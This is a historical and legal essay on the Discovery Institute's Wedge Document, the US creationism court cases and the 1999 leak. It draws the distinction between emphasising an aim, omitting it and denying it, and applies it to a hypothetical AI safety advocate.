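# The Wedge Document and the Dover trial as a precedent for AI safety advocacy

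## Creationism in American courts and the idea of a moderate framing

The Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank, produced the Wedge Document in 1998 as a strategy and fundraising paper. The institute is the main promoter of intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause best explains certain features of living things. Advocates of intelligent design decline to name that cause in their scientific case. The document, which leaked in 1999, set out religious goals that the public case left out. Jones (2005), the federal judge in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, used it together with stronger evidence in ruling that a Pennsylvania school district had promoted religion by directing pupils to intelligent design.

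The Dover case bears on what happens to a campaign when somebody proves that its advocates hold a stronger aim than the one they present. This matters to people who campaign for government action on artificial intelligence, since some of them want much more than they request. But the outcome at Dover depended heavily on a peculiarity of American law, under which the reasons behind a school policy could make it illegal. Opponents of evolution had known this for decades and had learned to word their writing with it in mind.

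### Why motive was evidence

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids any law "respecting an establishment of religion". Courts apply this rule, known as the Establishment Clause, to states and school boards as well as to Congress. A public school may teach the history of religions or study the Bible as literature, but it may not promote a faith. A school board can promote a faith without mentioning one. For example, an instruction to biology teachers to skip the chapter on evolution contains no theology, but whether it is lawful may depend on why the board gave it.

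From 1971, judges decided such cases using the Lemon test, named after *Lemon v. Kurtzman*. A law had to have a secular purpose, its main effect could neither advance nor inhibit religion, and it could not excessively entangle government with religion. A law that failed any of these requirements was unconstitutional. Under the first requirement, the purpose test, the two sides had to prove or disprove motive in court. Judges looked at the wording of the law, the events that led up to it and what its sponsors said while passing it.

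The endorsement test grew out of a 1984 opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who worried that a government that favours a religion tells everyone else they are outsiders. To apply the test, a judge imagines a reasonable observer who knows the policy's wording, its origins and the community's history, and decides whether that person would see the policy as a sign of official favour. Jones explained that the observer does not try to find out what officials privately wanted. But the observer does know the public record, so evidence of motive still became part of the analysis.

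Campaigners against evolution therefore had a legal reason to speak in secular terms, as well as any hope of persuading more people. Stating a religious reason could lose them a court case, depending on who said it and when.

### From bans to "creation science"

In 1928 Arkansas voters made it a crime to teach, in any state-supported school or university, that mankind descended from a lower order of animals. Offenders faced a fine of up to $500 and the loss of their jobs. The state appears never to have prosecuted anyone. In 1965 the Little Rock schools adopted a biology textbook with a chapter on evolution. Susan Epperson, a young teacher, was expected to teach the chapter even though doing so was a crime, so she sued.

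Arkansas had adapted its 1928 law from the Tennessee statute of 1925 under which the teacher John Scopes stood trial. Tennessee's legislators made their religious motive explicit by banning the teaching of any theory that denied the Bible's story of divine creation, but the Arkansas version didn't mention the Bible. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968), Justice Abe Fortas guessed that the publicity of the Scopes trial had prompted the more careful wording, and he held that the motive was the same. Supporters of the Arkansas measure had run a newspaper advertisement headed "The Bible or atheism, which?", and nobody defending the law in court offered a non-religious reason for it. Justice Hugo Black voted with the majority but objected to inferring the voters' motive. He wrote that they might merely have wanted a controversial subject out of the schools, and that judges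 had no dependable way to tell.

After 1968 no state could ban the teaching of evolution on religious grounds. Opponents of evolution turned to laws that gave the biblical account equal time, but in 1975 a federal appeals court struck down one such law for favoring the Bible's version. According to Jones, opponents then put the same beliefs into scientific-sounding language and used laws to require schools to teach them as "creation science" alongside evolution.

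Paul Ellwanger, a South Carolina respiratory therapist with no training in law or science, drafted a model bill of this kind and sent it around the country. Arkansas enacted it in March 1981 as Act 590, correcting little more than typing errors. The state senate discussed it for a few minutes, and a house committee considered it for fifteen minutes without hearing from a scientist. The act required "balanced treatment" for evolution and creation science. It defined creation science as the evidence for six propositions: that the universe, energy and life began suddenly from nothing; that mutation and natural selection could not have produced all living kinds from one organism; that kinds change only within fixed limits; that humans and apes have separate ancestry; that catastrophes, including a worldwide flood, explain the earth's geology; and that the earth and its living kinds are fairly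 young. The act also forbade religious instruction and any reference to religious writings.

Those who sued to stop the Arkansas law included the state's Methodist, Episcopal, Roman Catholic and African Methodist Episcopal bishops, so the case did not simply set believers against unbelievers. The court obtained Ellwanger's letters by subpoena, and the trial judge quoted them at length in *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education* (Overton, 1982). Ellwanger told a Florida state senator that allies should keep their Christian testimony out of any letter that might reach people they were trying to convince, and could put it on a separate sheet if they felt moved to give it. He advised Bill Keith, a Louisiana state senator, to use leaders who were not ministers, since ministers could do a great deal "from behind the scenes". He warned an Arkansas lobbyist that mixing "creation-science with creation-religion"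 would damage the bill and might even turn the higher courts against it. He had replaced "creationism" with "creation science" in his draft because he had the impression that people found the older word too religious, although he did not himself believe that creation science was a science.

Ellwanger's letters did not decide the case alone. Overton wrote that the religious purposes of the bill's author and of the local residents who had sought a sponsor for it might not be very persuasive by themselves. He also considered the conduct of the sponsor, Senator James Holsted, who had told a newspaper during the debate, but had not said on the senate floor, that the bill presupposed a divine creator. Overton noted too that the legislature had made no inquiry and that the state had a long history of opposing evolution. He then held that the act's wording would have been enough to decide the case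 without any of this evidence. He found that the flood, the young earth and the term "kinds" all came from Genesis. He also found that creation science was not science, because it relied on supernatural intervention that no observation could test, and so the act had no real effect except to advance religion.

### *Edwards* and the opening it left

Overton's order bound only officials in Arkansas. Louisiana had its own law, based on the same model bill and sponsored by Senator Keith, to whom Ellwanger had written. Louisiana's schools could omit both evolution and creation science, but a school that taught one had to teach the other. The state defended this requirement as protecting academic freedom.

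The U.S. Supreme Court's *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987) ruled against Louisiana by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that courts normally defer to the purpose a legislature states, but that the statement must be "sincere and not a sham". He tested this by comparing the stated purpose with what the law did. Louisiana's teachers could already present any scientific theory they liked, so the act gave them no new freedom, and it took away their freedom to teach evolution by itself. It required curriculum guides for creation science but not for evolution, and protected only creation scientists from discrimination. Senator Keith had told a hearing that he would rather schools taught neither subject, which was inconsistent with wanting pupils to see all the evidence. The hearings also included plenty of open talk about a creator, but Brennan inferred much of his case about the act's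 aim from the poor fit between its stated purpose and its provisions.

Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought it hopeless to try to determine legislators' motives, since a legislator may vote for a bill to bring jobs to his district or to repay a favour. He asked whether a law that passed by 26 votes to 25 should be struck down if one of the 26 wanted only to advance religion. He also pointed out that nobody would strike down a law to feed the hungry because religious belief had moved the legislators to pass it. He argued that one sincere secular purpose should be enough, whether or not the law was likely to achieve it, and he found ample evidence that Louisiana's legislators sincerely wanted to stop schools from indoctrinating pupils.

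Scalia's example of the hungry is a good one. The best answer to it is Brennan's comparison. A law to feed the hungry does feed them, whatever the legislators believe about God, while Louisiana's act did very little for academic freedom as most people understand the phrase. Scalia's complaint about counting motives is harder to answer, and later judges never really settled it.

In a reservation that mattered a great deal later, Brennan wrote that legislatures could still require schools to teach scientific critiques of prevailing theories, and that schools might teach a variety of theories about human origins if the intent was clearly to improve science teaching. The U.S. Supreme Court had barred every state from requiring creation science, but it had left room for anything that could pass as secular science with a secular purpose. Jones found that intelligent design in its current form dates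 from after this decision.

The Supreme Court has since dropped these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022) describes how the Court, ruling six to three for a football coach who prayed on the field after games, said it had abandoned the Lemon test. The same decision ended the endorsement test, according to Education Next (2022), and judges must now look to historical practices and understandings. Brennan had thought history of little use in cases about public schools, since free public schooling barely existed when the Constitution was written. The change has affected classrooms. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a law that put the Ten Commandments on classroom walls, but a federal appeals court has now allowed Texas to enforce such a law, according to Edison's *Texas can require Ten Commandments in classrooms, court says* (2026). Opponents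 have asked the Supreme Court to intervene, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court asked to review law requiring the Ten Commandments in public schools* (2026). Proof of a religious motive may now count for much less in an American court than it did in 2005.

### Four ways of saying less than one means

A moderate framing is a public case that states a milder or narrower aim than the one its advocates hold. A concealed goal is an aim that advocates keep from the audience whose decision they seek, whether or not they tell others. People who conceal a goal have often told many friends about it. Ellwanger wrote freely to sympathetic senators, but he wanted to keep his goal from people who were undecided and, eventually, from the judges. Exposure is the moment when evidence of the goal reaches the audience the advocates kept it from.

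A moderate framing need not conceal a goal. A parent who complains to a school board about errors in a biology textbook, and openly says that she also believes in Genesis, is choosing what to emphasize, as everyone who speaks in public does.

Ellwanger's use of a separate sheet of paper was a form of omission, meant to keep certain readers from learning of an aim that might have changed their minds, though nothing in the letter they received had to be false. The line between emphasis and omission is blurry, and it depends on how much the audience would care and how easily it could find out. A fair check is whether the advocate would mind the audience reading the letters to allies, as Ellwanger plainly would have.

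Denial goes further than omission, because it gives people a false belief instead of leaving them uninformed. *Creation/Evolution Journal*, published by the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, reported an example from the Arkansas trial. The act's defence claimed that any resemblance between its definition of creation science and certain religious beliefs was a "mere coincidence". A person who makes such a claim may believe it, in which case it is a mistake. Lying under oath is a crime, and it requires the witness to know that the statement is false. Jones concluded that members of the Dover school board lied under oath to hide their religious motives.

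Courts applying the purpose test made none of these distinctions. A law could fail even if all its supporters had been frank, as the Arkansas ban of 1928 did. Scalia objected that the U.S. Supreme Court had in effect accused Louisiana's legislators of lying, but the judges were asking why the government had acted. Whether advocates had misled anybody is a separate question, and the one that applies to other campaigns.

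### The terms of AI safety advocacy

AI safety advocates try to win public or government action against severe harms from advanced AI. Many care most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of their funding comes from effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out where money or a career will do the most good. Advocates who agree about the danger can disagree widely about the remedy. Some would be content with testing and disclosure, while others want governments to stop companies from building more capable systems.

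Suppose a woman who wants AI development halted visits a legislator and asks only for incident reporting, a rule that companies must notify a government office when their systems cause serious harm or come close to it. This is a moderate framing. If she has published an article under her own name arguing for a halt, and thinks reporting is worth having in any case, she has chosen an emphasis. If she takes the article down before the meeting so that the legislator won't find it, she has omitted an aim. If the legislator asks whether she wants a halt and she says no, she has denied it. If she gives that answer as a sworn witness before a committee, she has lied under oath. In every case the bill is the same, and it would do what she says it does.

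## What the Wedge Document says and what its authors said in public, 1991–1998

The Supreme Court's 1987 ruling against creation science helped produce the movement that replaced it. Phillip Johnson, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, was on sabbatical in London that year. He bought Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker*, which defends Darwin's theory, and Michael Denton's *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis*, which attacks it. He also read briefs from the Louisiana case that led to the ruling. The National Academy of Sciences had defined science as admitting only natural causes, and Johnson decided that the creationists never had a chance under this definition.

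Paul Nelson, a young-earth creationist who became one of Johnson's colleagues, told this story in a Christian journal in 2002. Barbara Forrest, a Louisiana professor who has studied and opposes the movement, read his account aloud at the Dover trial. The transcript is on the TalkOrigins Archive, a website about the dispute over evolution.

Johnson also had a religious reason to care. He had become a Christian at 38, after his marriage broke down, and he said the experience had made him wonder why naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, dominated intellectual life. In *Darwin on Trial* (1991) he attacked both the evidence for evolution and the rule that science may consider only natural causes. In March 1992 he spoke at a conference in Texas with Michael Behe, a biochemist, William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Stephen Meyer, a philosopher of science. That July the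 palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called Johnson's book "abysmally written" in a review for *Scientific American*. The magazine refused to publish Johnson's reply, so his supporters mailed it to thousands of university professors with a covering letter. Forrest (2001) reports in *How Intelligent Design Creationism Is Wedging Its Way* that 39 people signed the letter and that nine of them later became fellows of the Discovery Institute's center for intelligent design.

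In June 1993 Johnson invited a smaller group to Pajaro Dunes, a California beach town. Only three of the fourteen people there were traditional creationists, by Nelson's count. Behe used the meeting to try out an idea he called irreducible complexity. Some bacteria swim by means of a flagellum, a filament that works like an outboard motor and needs dozens of parts. Behe argued that the motor does nothing until all the parts are in place, so natural selection, which keeps only changes that are useful at once, could not have assembled it step by step. (Biologists reply that the parts may have had other uses first.)

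The group still had no institution and little money. Bruce Chapman, a former Seattle councilman and Reagan aide, had founded the Discovery Institute in 1990 and was running it on small grants, mostly for work on subjects such as transport. In December 1993 he read Meyer's (1993) *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece, *A Scopes Trial for the '90s*, about a California biology instructor in trouble after students complained about him. Chapman told the journalist Ross Anderson, who worked briefly at the institute and later wrote about it, that he at first took the case for "political correctness run amok". Anderson's *Evolution of a think tank* reports that some critics thought Chapman adopted intelligent design to pay for his other projects. But William Ruckelshaus, a former board member who disagreed with Chapman about intelligent design, said Chapman felt very strongly about it.

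Chapman and his college roommate George Gilder, a conservative writer, then went to the Ahmansons, a wealthy and very conservative family in Southern California. Meyer had tutored one of the Ahmanson children in science. The family pledged $250,000 a year for three years, according to Seattle Weekly's *Discovery's Creation*, a history of the institute. In the summer of 1995 the group held a conference called "The Death of Materialism and the Renewal of Culture". The institute opened the Center for the Renewal of Science and Culture in 1996. Meyer and the political scientist John West directed it, Johnson advised it, and Behe, Dembski, Nelson and the biologist Jonathan Wells were its first full-time research fellows. That November more than 160 academics, most of them from secular universities, attended a conference on intelligent design at Biola University, a Christian college near Los Angeles.

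### The plan the Center wrote for its donors

The Center wrote the Wedge Document in the summer of 1998. Discovery Institute's *'The Wedge' Document* (1998) ends with a list of events from the previous three weeks, including a *Newsweek* cover story called "Science finds God" and an invitation for Meyer to testify before the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights. Meyer appeared before the commission on August 21 (U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, 1998). In *The “Wedge Document”*, a later reply to its critics, the Discovery Institute described the document as an early fundraising proposal.

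The likely donors were religious. In the autumn of 1998 Fieldstead and Company, through which Howard Ahmanson gave his money, raised its grant to $300,000 a year for five years. The Stewardship Foundation promised $200,000 a year for the same period, and the Maclellan Foundation gave $400,000 for 1999. Both foundations describe their missions as evangelical. The Center had good reason to emphasize God when asking evangelicals for money, so the document may overstate how religious its aims were. But Johnson was writing much the same things in his books.

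The document begins with the idea that God created human beings in his image. The Center credited this idea with most of the West's achievements, including democracy, human rights and free enterprise. It accused Darwin, Marx and Freud of replacing it with a picture of people as animals or machines, governed by biology, chemistry and their surroundings. The Center called this outlook materialism, the belief that matter and energy are all there is. It blamed materialism for moral relativism, a loss of personal responsibility that it saw in criminal justice and welfare, and coercive governments that promised heaven on earth. The Center wanted "nothing less than the overthrow of materialism and its cultural legacies".

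Evolution mattered to the Center because it gave materialism scientific support. The document takes its name from a metaphor in which materialist science is a giant tree, and a fairly small wedge can split the trunk if it enters at the weakest points. Johnson's criticism of Darwin was the thin edge, and Behe's popular book *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) followed it. Intelligent design would widen the split by offering an alternative, a science "consonant with Christian and theistic convictions". So the Center had cultural and religious reasons for targeting evolution, but its fellows give every sign of having believed their biological claims.

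The plan had three phases, which could overlap:

- **Research, writing and publication.** The Center would pay for fellowships and for two research programs, one on fossils under Paul Chien and one in molecular biology under Douglas Axe.
- **Publicity and opinion-making.** It would cultivate journalists, congressional staff, talk-show hosts and seminary presidents, and would help to produce a television documentary. It would also build support among its "natural constituency, namely, Christians", mainly through seminars in apologetics, the defence of the faith by argument.
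- **Cultural confrontation and renewal.** It would challenge materialist scientists to debate at universities, look into legal help if public schools resisted intelligent design, and then turn to the social sciences and humanities.

The Center hoped to finish much of the first two phases between 1999 and 2003.

The Wedge Document lists two "governing goals". The first was to defeat scientific materialism, along with the moral, cultural and political damage that the Center blamed on it. The second was for a "theistic understanding" of nature and human beings, as God's creation, to take the place of materialist explanations. The document's five-year goals were for scientists to accept intelligent design as an alternative and for new national debates to begin on education, personal responsibility and "life issues", a phrase that usually refers to abortion and euthanasia. Its twenty-year goals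 were for intelligent design to become the dominant view in science, to influence fields from biochemistry to the fine arts, and to "permeate our religious, cultural, moral and political life".

Many of the five-year targets were precise enough to check. The Center wanted a major public debate with Darwinists by 2003, thirty books on design and its implications for subjects such as sex, medicine and law, and a hundred academic or technical articles by its fellows. It also wanted a magazine like *Time* to run a cover story and ten states to begin including intelligent design in their science curricula. Under "spiritual and cultural renewal" it hoped that major denominations would repudiate Darwinism and that opinion polls would shift on sexuality, abortion and belief in God.

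Under the heading "scientific achievements", the Wedge Document also lists an active movement in Israel, Britain and other countries, ten fellows teaching at major universities, two universities where intelligent design had become the dominant view, and some influence on social science and law reform. These are all ways of gaining acceptance, and the list includes nothing that a scientist might discover.

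### The case for a more innocent reading

Most of this is ordinary work for a think tank. Think tanks generally try to change what people believe through books, conferences, newspaper articles and friendly contacts in government. The Center called the first phase the essential one because, without solid scholarship, the project would be "just another attempt to indoctrinate instead of persuade". The Center wrote this for its supporters, so it can't have meant the statement only to reassure critics.

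The Center also funded scholarship, awarding more than $270,000 in research grants in its first year and offering full-year fellowships of $40,000 to $50,000. The institute says fellowships were the largest program in its budget. The Wedge Document reports that Cambridge University Press was about to publish Dembski's *The Design Inference* and that the University of Chicago Press had agreed to publish a book by Nelson.

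The Wedge Document contains no proposal for religious government, though some critics later accused the institute of planning a theocracy. Forrest thought it ominous that Howard Ahmanson, a donor, had sat until 1995 on the board of the Chalcedon Foundation, whose supporters want civil law to follow the Bible. A donor's other causes are weak evidence of what the fellows wanted. The document's plan for public schools comes closest to compulsion, because pupils have to attend.

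Very little of the research happened, which weakens the innocent reading. Forrest searched the scientific databases in 2000 and found forty-five articles that might be by Chien, who ran the fossil program, but none was about the fossils or intelligent design. Chien had trained as a biologist and worked on marine life and pollution. When an interviewer suggested in 1997 that he might add "paleontologist" to his credentials, he said he was more interested in working "on the popular level". Behe had published no research on intelligent design in a scientific journal either. Dembski told a conference in October 2002 that the scientific side was "lagging behind", which he attributed to the movement's outstanding success at getting a cultural hearing.

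James Still had predicted something like this soon after the document leaked. In *Discovery Institute's "Wedge Project" Circulates Online*, he objected that nobody can schedule a scientific discovery, and that a publicity campaign running over the same five years would put pressure on researchers to reach the desired answer. Jay Richards, who managed the Center's programs, told him that scholarship would come "first and foremost". Richards may well have meant it. Many honest research programs fail, and the Center had started this one with four full-time fellows. But the publicity went ahead even though the research fell behind, which is easier to understand if the Center regarded its conclusion as already settled.

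### What each audience heard

By 1998 the Center and its fellows were addressing several audiences. The table shows some of their statements side by side, including a few from shortly after that year.

| Audience | Speaker and date | What they heard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | The Center, 1998 | The goal is for people to understand that God created nature and human beings. | Discovery Institute |
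| Christian activists | Johnson, 1999 | Darwin's theory contradicts every word of the Bible, and the Gospel of John is the place to look for the truth. | TalkOrigins Archive |
| Visitors to the website | The Center, from about 1996 | The Center is challenging materialism and its "destructive cultural legacies". | Discovery Institute |
| University professors | Behe, Dembski, Meyer and 36 others, about 1992 | Most of the signers are Christians, and they want a critical look at Darwinism that does not require a young earth. | Forrest |
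| School officials | The institute's legal guidebook, by 2000 | Design is the best explanation for the sudden appearance of animal groups in the fossil record. | Forrest |
| Newspaper readers in Spokane | Meyer, March 1998 | Intelligent design is an inference from biological data and does not rest on religious authority. | Discovery Institute |

Johnson was the most open of them about religion. In *Reason in the Balance* (1995), from a Christian publisher, he called himself a "theistic realist", meaning someone who assumes that God made the universe for a purpose and expects this to leave evidence that science can detect. He wrote elsewhere that he and his colleagues regarded theistic realism as "the defining concept of our movement", and Forrest later read that passage aloud before Jones. He gave the 1999 speech in the table at a conference called Reclaiming America for Christ. In 2003 he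 told the Christian magazine *World* that all he really wanted from the scientific evidence was to remove an obstacle to believing that the creator is the God of the Bible.

The plaintiffs' lawyers in the Dover case chose these passages, and Forrest was their witness, so the passages are not a random sample of what Johnson said. But they are his own words, and they vary little over eight years.

Dembski and Behe each had a technical argument, which they also explained differently in different places. Forrest testified that Dembski had written in 1992 that he meant a supernatural designer, not space aliens. In 1998 Cambridge published his book, and he was also editing the papers from the Biola conference for InterVarsity, a Christian press, as *Mere Creation: Science, Faith and Intelligent Design*. Behe wrote *Darwin's Black Box* for general readers, and according to Forrest, he argued in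 its last chapter that science should admit supernatural explanations. His faculty web page mentioned intelligent design only through a photograph of him holding the book and a link to a creationist site. He spoke about intelligent design at many churches and religious gatherings but did not present it at scientific meetings because he thought they were the wrong place for it.

These statements don't contradict each other. Meyer told readers in Spokane what he considered the evidence for design, while the Center told donors what it hoped would follow once people accepted that evidence. A person can sincerely believe both. The institute's later defence relied on this distinction between the basis of a theory and its implications. The distinction is reasonable, but a parent in Spokane who read only Meyer's article would not have known that his Center wanted intelligent design to change what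 people thought about abortion.

Some of this was deliberate. In 1996, when the strategy was taking shape, Johnson advised his allies to set biblical questions aside for the time being. He said that bringing in the Bible raised the stereotype of *Inherit the Wind*, the play that portrays the prosecutors of John Scopes as bigots, and that it "closes minds instead of opening them". He added that the movement should not want to threaten scientific inquiry, "or seem to want to". He also had a better motive, which was to let people who disagreed about Genesis work together until the science was clearer. Nelson called the result a "big tent" in which believers in a young earth and an old one could postpone their quarrel. Still, Johnson's advice is much like Paul Ellwanger's recommendation of a separate sheet to his creation-science allies. The big difference is that Johnson put his views in books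 rather than in private letters, as Ellwanger did.

### How much was secret

The aim itself was public. Johnson devoted a chapter of *Defeating Darwinism by Opening Minds* (1997) to the wedge, explained the metaphor with a log instead of a tree, and told readers to affirm the reality of God by challenging materialism. Meyer published *The Origin of Life and the Death of Materialism* (1996) as an essay in *The Intercollegiate Review*, a conservative journal. Chapman wrote in the institute's 1996 journal for members that the previous summer's conference had helped mobilize support for an attack on the scientific argument for materialism.

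The website is even better evidence, because anyone could read it. Richards told Still that the Center's mission statement and goals had been there since 1996. The institute says that much of the text that offended people had also appeared in the Center's brochure. Both claims come from an organization defending itself, but Forrest, who had no wish to help it, found pages on the site with wording identical to the document's introduction. She used the match to show that the document was genuine, but it also weakens the idea that the introduction revealed a hidden purpose.

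In one place, the Center's website was blunter than the Wedge Document. The Center told donors in the document that recent science had reopened the case for "a broadly theistic understanding of nature". Forrest testified that on an early version of the site, the same sentence ended with the case for "the supernatural".

The public had not seen the detailed plan, with its timetable, numerical targets and list of influential people to cultivate. Forrest, writing before the institute acknowledged the document, noted that Johnson had spoken openly about the strategy but had never set out its logistics. According to Seattle Weekly, the leaked copy was stamped "TOP SECRET" and "NOT FOR DISTRIBUTION". The stamps may have been a joke, or the usual caution of an office that didn't want rivals to see its fundraising. They do suggest that the Center would have minded if a state school board had read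 the document.

Reporters could get an answer if they asked about God. When Seattle Weekly's *The New Creationists* raised the subject in about 2001, Chapman said, "Of course that's the implication." He also spoke freely about his social aims, complaining that genetic explanations of behaviour were undermining personal responsibility. The Center had written much the same to donors. By then the document had been on the internet for two years, so he had little left to conceal. In the same interview he insisted that teachers should be free to present "scientific arguments—not religious arguments".

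So the Center stated its religious aim in print to some audiences and left it out for others, mainly schools and the secular press. Johnson's stated reason was that talk of the Bible closed minds, but as a law professor who had studied the Louisiana case, he also knew that a religious purpose could lead a court to rule against a school board. A curious board member could have found the religious aim on the Center's website or in Johnson's books, but she would not have learned there that the Center was counting on ten states to change their science curricula by 2003.

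## The leak of 1999 and the years in which it changed little, 1999–2004

Matt Duss worked part-time in the mail room of a human-resources firm in downtown Seattle. In late January 1999 somebody handed him a document of about ten pages to photocopy. It was stamped "TOP SECRET" and "NOT FOR DISTRIBUTION", and its cover showed a triangular diagram over a blurry print of Michelangelo's God giving life to Adam. Duss leafed through it, did the job and kept a copy. Within a week he had shown it to Tim Rhodes, a friend who shared his interest in evolution and in how ideas spread. Rhodes scanned the pages and put them on the web on February 5, according to Seattle Weekly, which published the story seven years later.

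Rhodes told the Church of Virus mailing list about the document under the heading "A Peek Behind Enemy Lines", according to *Wedge strategy*, an online encyclopedia article that cites his message. Other accounts give later dates. Still wrote that an anonymous person obtained the paper on March 3, and Forrest wrote that it appeared on the internet that month. February is the better date for the leak because Rhodes's message is dated. March is probably when the paper reached the secularist websites. According to *The True History of the Wedge* (2006), a post on a blog for defenders of evolution, the names of Duss and Rhodes came out only in 2006, together with scans of the original.

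The posting had almost no immediate effect. Google had eight employees that week, and few people outside Seattle had heard of the Discovery Institute.

### The people who passed it on

The first substantial report was Still's, written for a secularist website called Internet Infidels. When he asked the Center about the paper, Jay Richards would neither confirm nor deny that it was genuine, though he thought it looked like an "older, summary overview" of the program. Forrest then had to authenticate it herself from the wording of the Center's website.

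Her essay grew into a book, *Creationism's Trojan Horse*, written with the biologist Paul Gross and published by Oxford University Press with a 2004 date. She later told Jones that she had spent three and a half years on the research and had interviewed none of the movement's members, because she wanted to see how they explained themselves to the audiences they were trying to reach. Other academics had begun to use the document too. In *Creationism and Intelligent Design*, a review article for geneticists, Pennock (2003) described the lobbying for intelligent design as guided by the wedge strategy.

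The institute later complained that Forrest could have asked it whether the paper was genuine, but Still had already asked and had not got an answer. By late 2002 Stephen Meyer, the Center's director, was treating the document as genuine. He told The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, that it "was stolen from our offices and placed on the Web without permission".

### "So what?"

The institute's full answer, *The "Wedge Document": So What?*, is undated. In it, the institute referred to a "nearly five year-old" proposal and to Forrest's book as newly published, so it was probably writing in late 2003 or early 2004. *Rebuttal to Irons* (DeWolf, West and Luskin, 2007), a law review article by three people from the institute, cites the reply as item 2101 on the institute's website. The article also cites item 1898, from March 2004, and item 2323, from December 2004. If the institute numbered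 its pages in order, the reply went online between March and December 2004. The encyclopedia article gives July 2005, which may be the date of a later version.

The institute took about five years to answer in full. It said it had long ignored its critics, "content to enjoy the notoriety", until their claims began to appear in mainstream news reports.

The reply is sarcastic in places but makes a serious argument. Discovery Institute described the document as an early fundraising proposal, much of it already public, and disowned none of it. It went through six passages that had offended people and wrote that it continued to affirm them all. Its comment on the overthrow of materialism begins "We admit it." The institute argued that materialism is a system of thought, not a government, so the only way to overthrow it is to persuade people that it is false. Everyone who argues in public, including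 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), hopes to persuade, and most such groups have a plan for doing so. The institute said that by a science "consonant with" Christian belief it meant one consistent with that belief, as Boyle and Newton had thought their own science was.

Some critics accused the institute of plotting a theocracy. It replied that its chairman at the time was Jewish and that his successor called himself "not religious". John West, one of the Center's leaders, ran a student seminar for several years in the 1990s and favoured the separation of church and state in it. The Wedge Document itself praises representative democracy and human rights, which suggests that it was not a plan to abolish them.

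The institute's last argument was that the religious hopes of Michael Behe, the Center's biochemist, could not refute his science. Richard Dawkins had praised Darwin for making it possible to be "an intellectually fulfilled atheist", and nobody thinks this refutes Dawkins's biology. The logic is correct, because whether a bacterial motor could have evolved doesn't depend on what Behe would like to be true.

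However, the six passages all came from the document's introduction and its summary of the strategy. The institute reprinted the whole text at the end but did not comment on the lists of goals, which include both a theistic understanding of nature and a target of ten state science curricula. A school official would have wanted to ask about these two goals and how they were connected, and those questions were harder to answer than the wilder accusation of theocracy.

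People at the institute have since described the document in other ways. In 2006 its spokesman Robert Crowther wrote to Seattle Weekly, "We never professed ignorance of the Wedge document", which had been on the institute's website for years. Roger Downey, the reporter, answered that the institute had professed ignorance of who wrote it, and still did. Many years later, in an online discussion called *20 Years Ago, the Intelligent Design Movement’s “Wedge Document” Was Exposed*, Paul Nelson, one of the Center's first fellows, said he had never read the whole document and did not know which staff member had written it. Ann Gauger, who had worked with the movement since 2005, called it an exaggerated fundraising appeal and compared it to an uncle's drunken outburst at a family party. Another participant asked how it could be an exaggeration if the institute had said in its reply that it stood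 by the text. Gauger said she didn't know whether the institute disagreed with any of it.

The earlier reply deserves more weight because the institute issued it officially, only a few years after the leak, and it fits what Phillip Johnson had been writing in his books. Gauger arrived later and had not read the document.

### A new name and a new picture

The Center changed its website banner and its name during these years. Until about April 1999 the banner showed the same Michelangelo painting as the cover of the Wedge Document. By October it showed God reaching out to a DNA double helix instead of to Adam. Two years later the Center switched to a photograph of the Hourglass Nebula, a cloud of gas that looks like a human eye. In August 2002 it dropped "Renewal" from its name and became the Center for Science and Culture. In July 2004 it put up a banner combining DNA, a piece of the US Constitution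 and Leonardo's drawing of a man in a circle.

Critics thought the Center was hiding its religion. NCSE's *Evolving Banners at the Discovery Institute*, the source of these dates, argued that the painting had contradicted the Center's denials of a religious motive and that "renewal" was an oddly inspirational word for a scientific body. The American Prospect wrote that the old name had obvious overtones of the culture war. The institute treated the new name as routine, noting in brackets in its reply that the Center had been "since named" something else, without giving a reason.

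The timing fits the critics' view only in part. The painting disappeared about two months after Rhodes's posting, which looks suspicious, but its replacement still had God in it. The word "Renewal" lasted another three years. The Center dropped it while trying to persuade the Ohio school board to change the state's science standards, so it may have been thinking more about school officials than about the leak. It then put the entire Wedge Document on its own website, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to hide its aims. The Center most likely made these changes to sound less religious to people who had never heard of it. Paul Ellwanger had chosen the term "creation science" for much the same reason.

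### What the movement gained after the leak

The leak doesn't seem to have driven donors away. The Center expected a budget of more than $1 million for 1999, and by 2000 it had forty-one fellows, up from four. But this is weak evidence that the leak did little damage, because the largest donors had agreed to their new grants in the autumn of 1998, before the leak, and a religious donor would hardly have objected to the document's religious aims.

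The school campaigns are a better test, because they depended on people outside the movement. In August 1999, six months after Rhodes's posting, the Kansas Board of Education deleted references to evolution from the state's science standards. According to *The Newest Evolution of Creationism* (Forrest, 2002), advocates of intelligent design heavily influenced the decision. The same year, parents in Skagit County, north of Seattle, learned that a biology teacher named Roger DeHart had for almost ten years been replacing part of the approved textbook with readings that favoured intelligent design. These came notably from *Of Pandas and People*, the textbook to which the Dover schools would later refer their pupils. Some parents and the ACLU threatened to sue. The institute publicly defended DeHart, saying that his academic freedom was at stake.

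In 2001 Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania sponsored an amendment to the No Child Left Behind Act, a major federal education law. The amendment was a "sense of the Senate", a statement of opinion with no legal force. Forrest described it as supporting the teaching of intelligent design and wrote that the movement almost got it into the act. The act itself helped the movement by making states write new science standards. Glenn Branch of NCSE told Physics Today's *Evolution Wars Show No Sign of Abating* that this partly explained the new wave of opposition to evolution, since states had to reconsider what they taught in biology.

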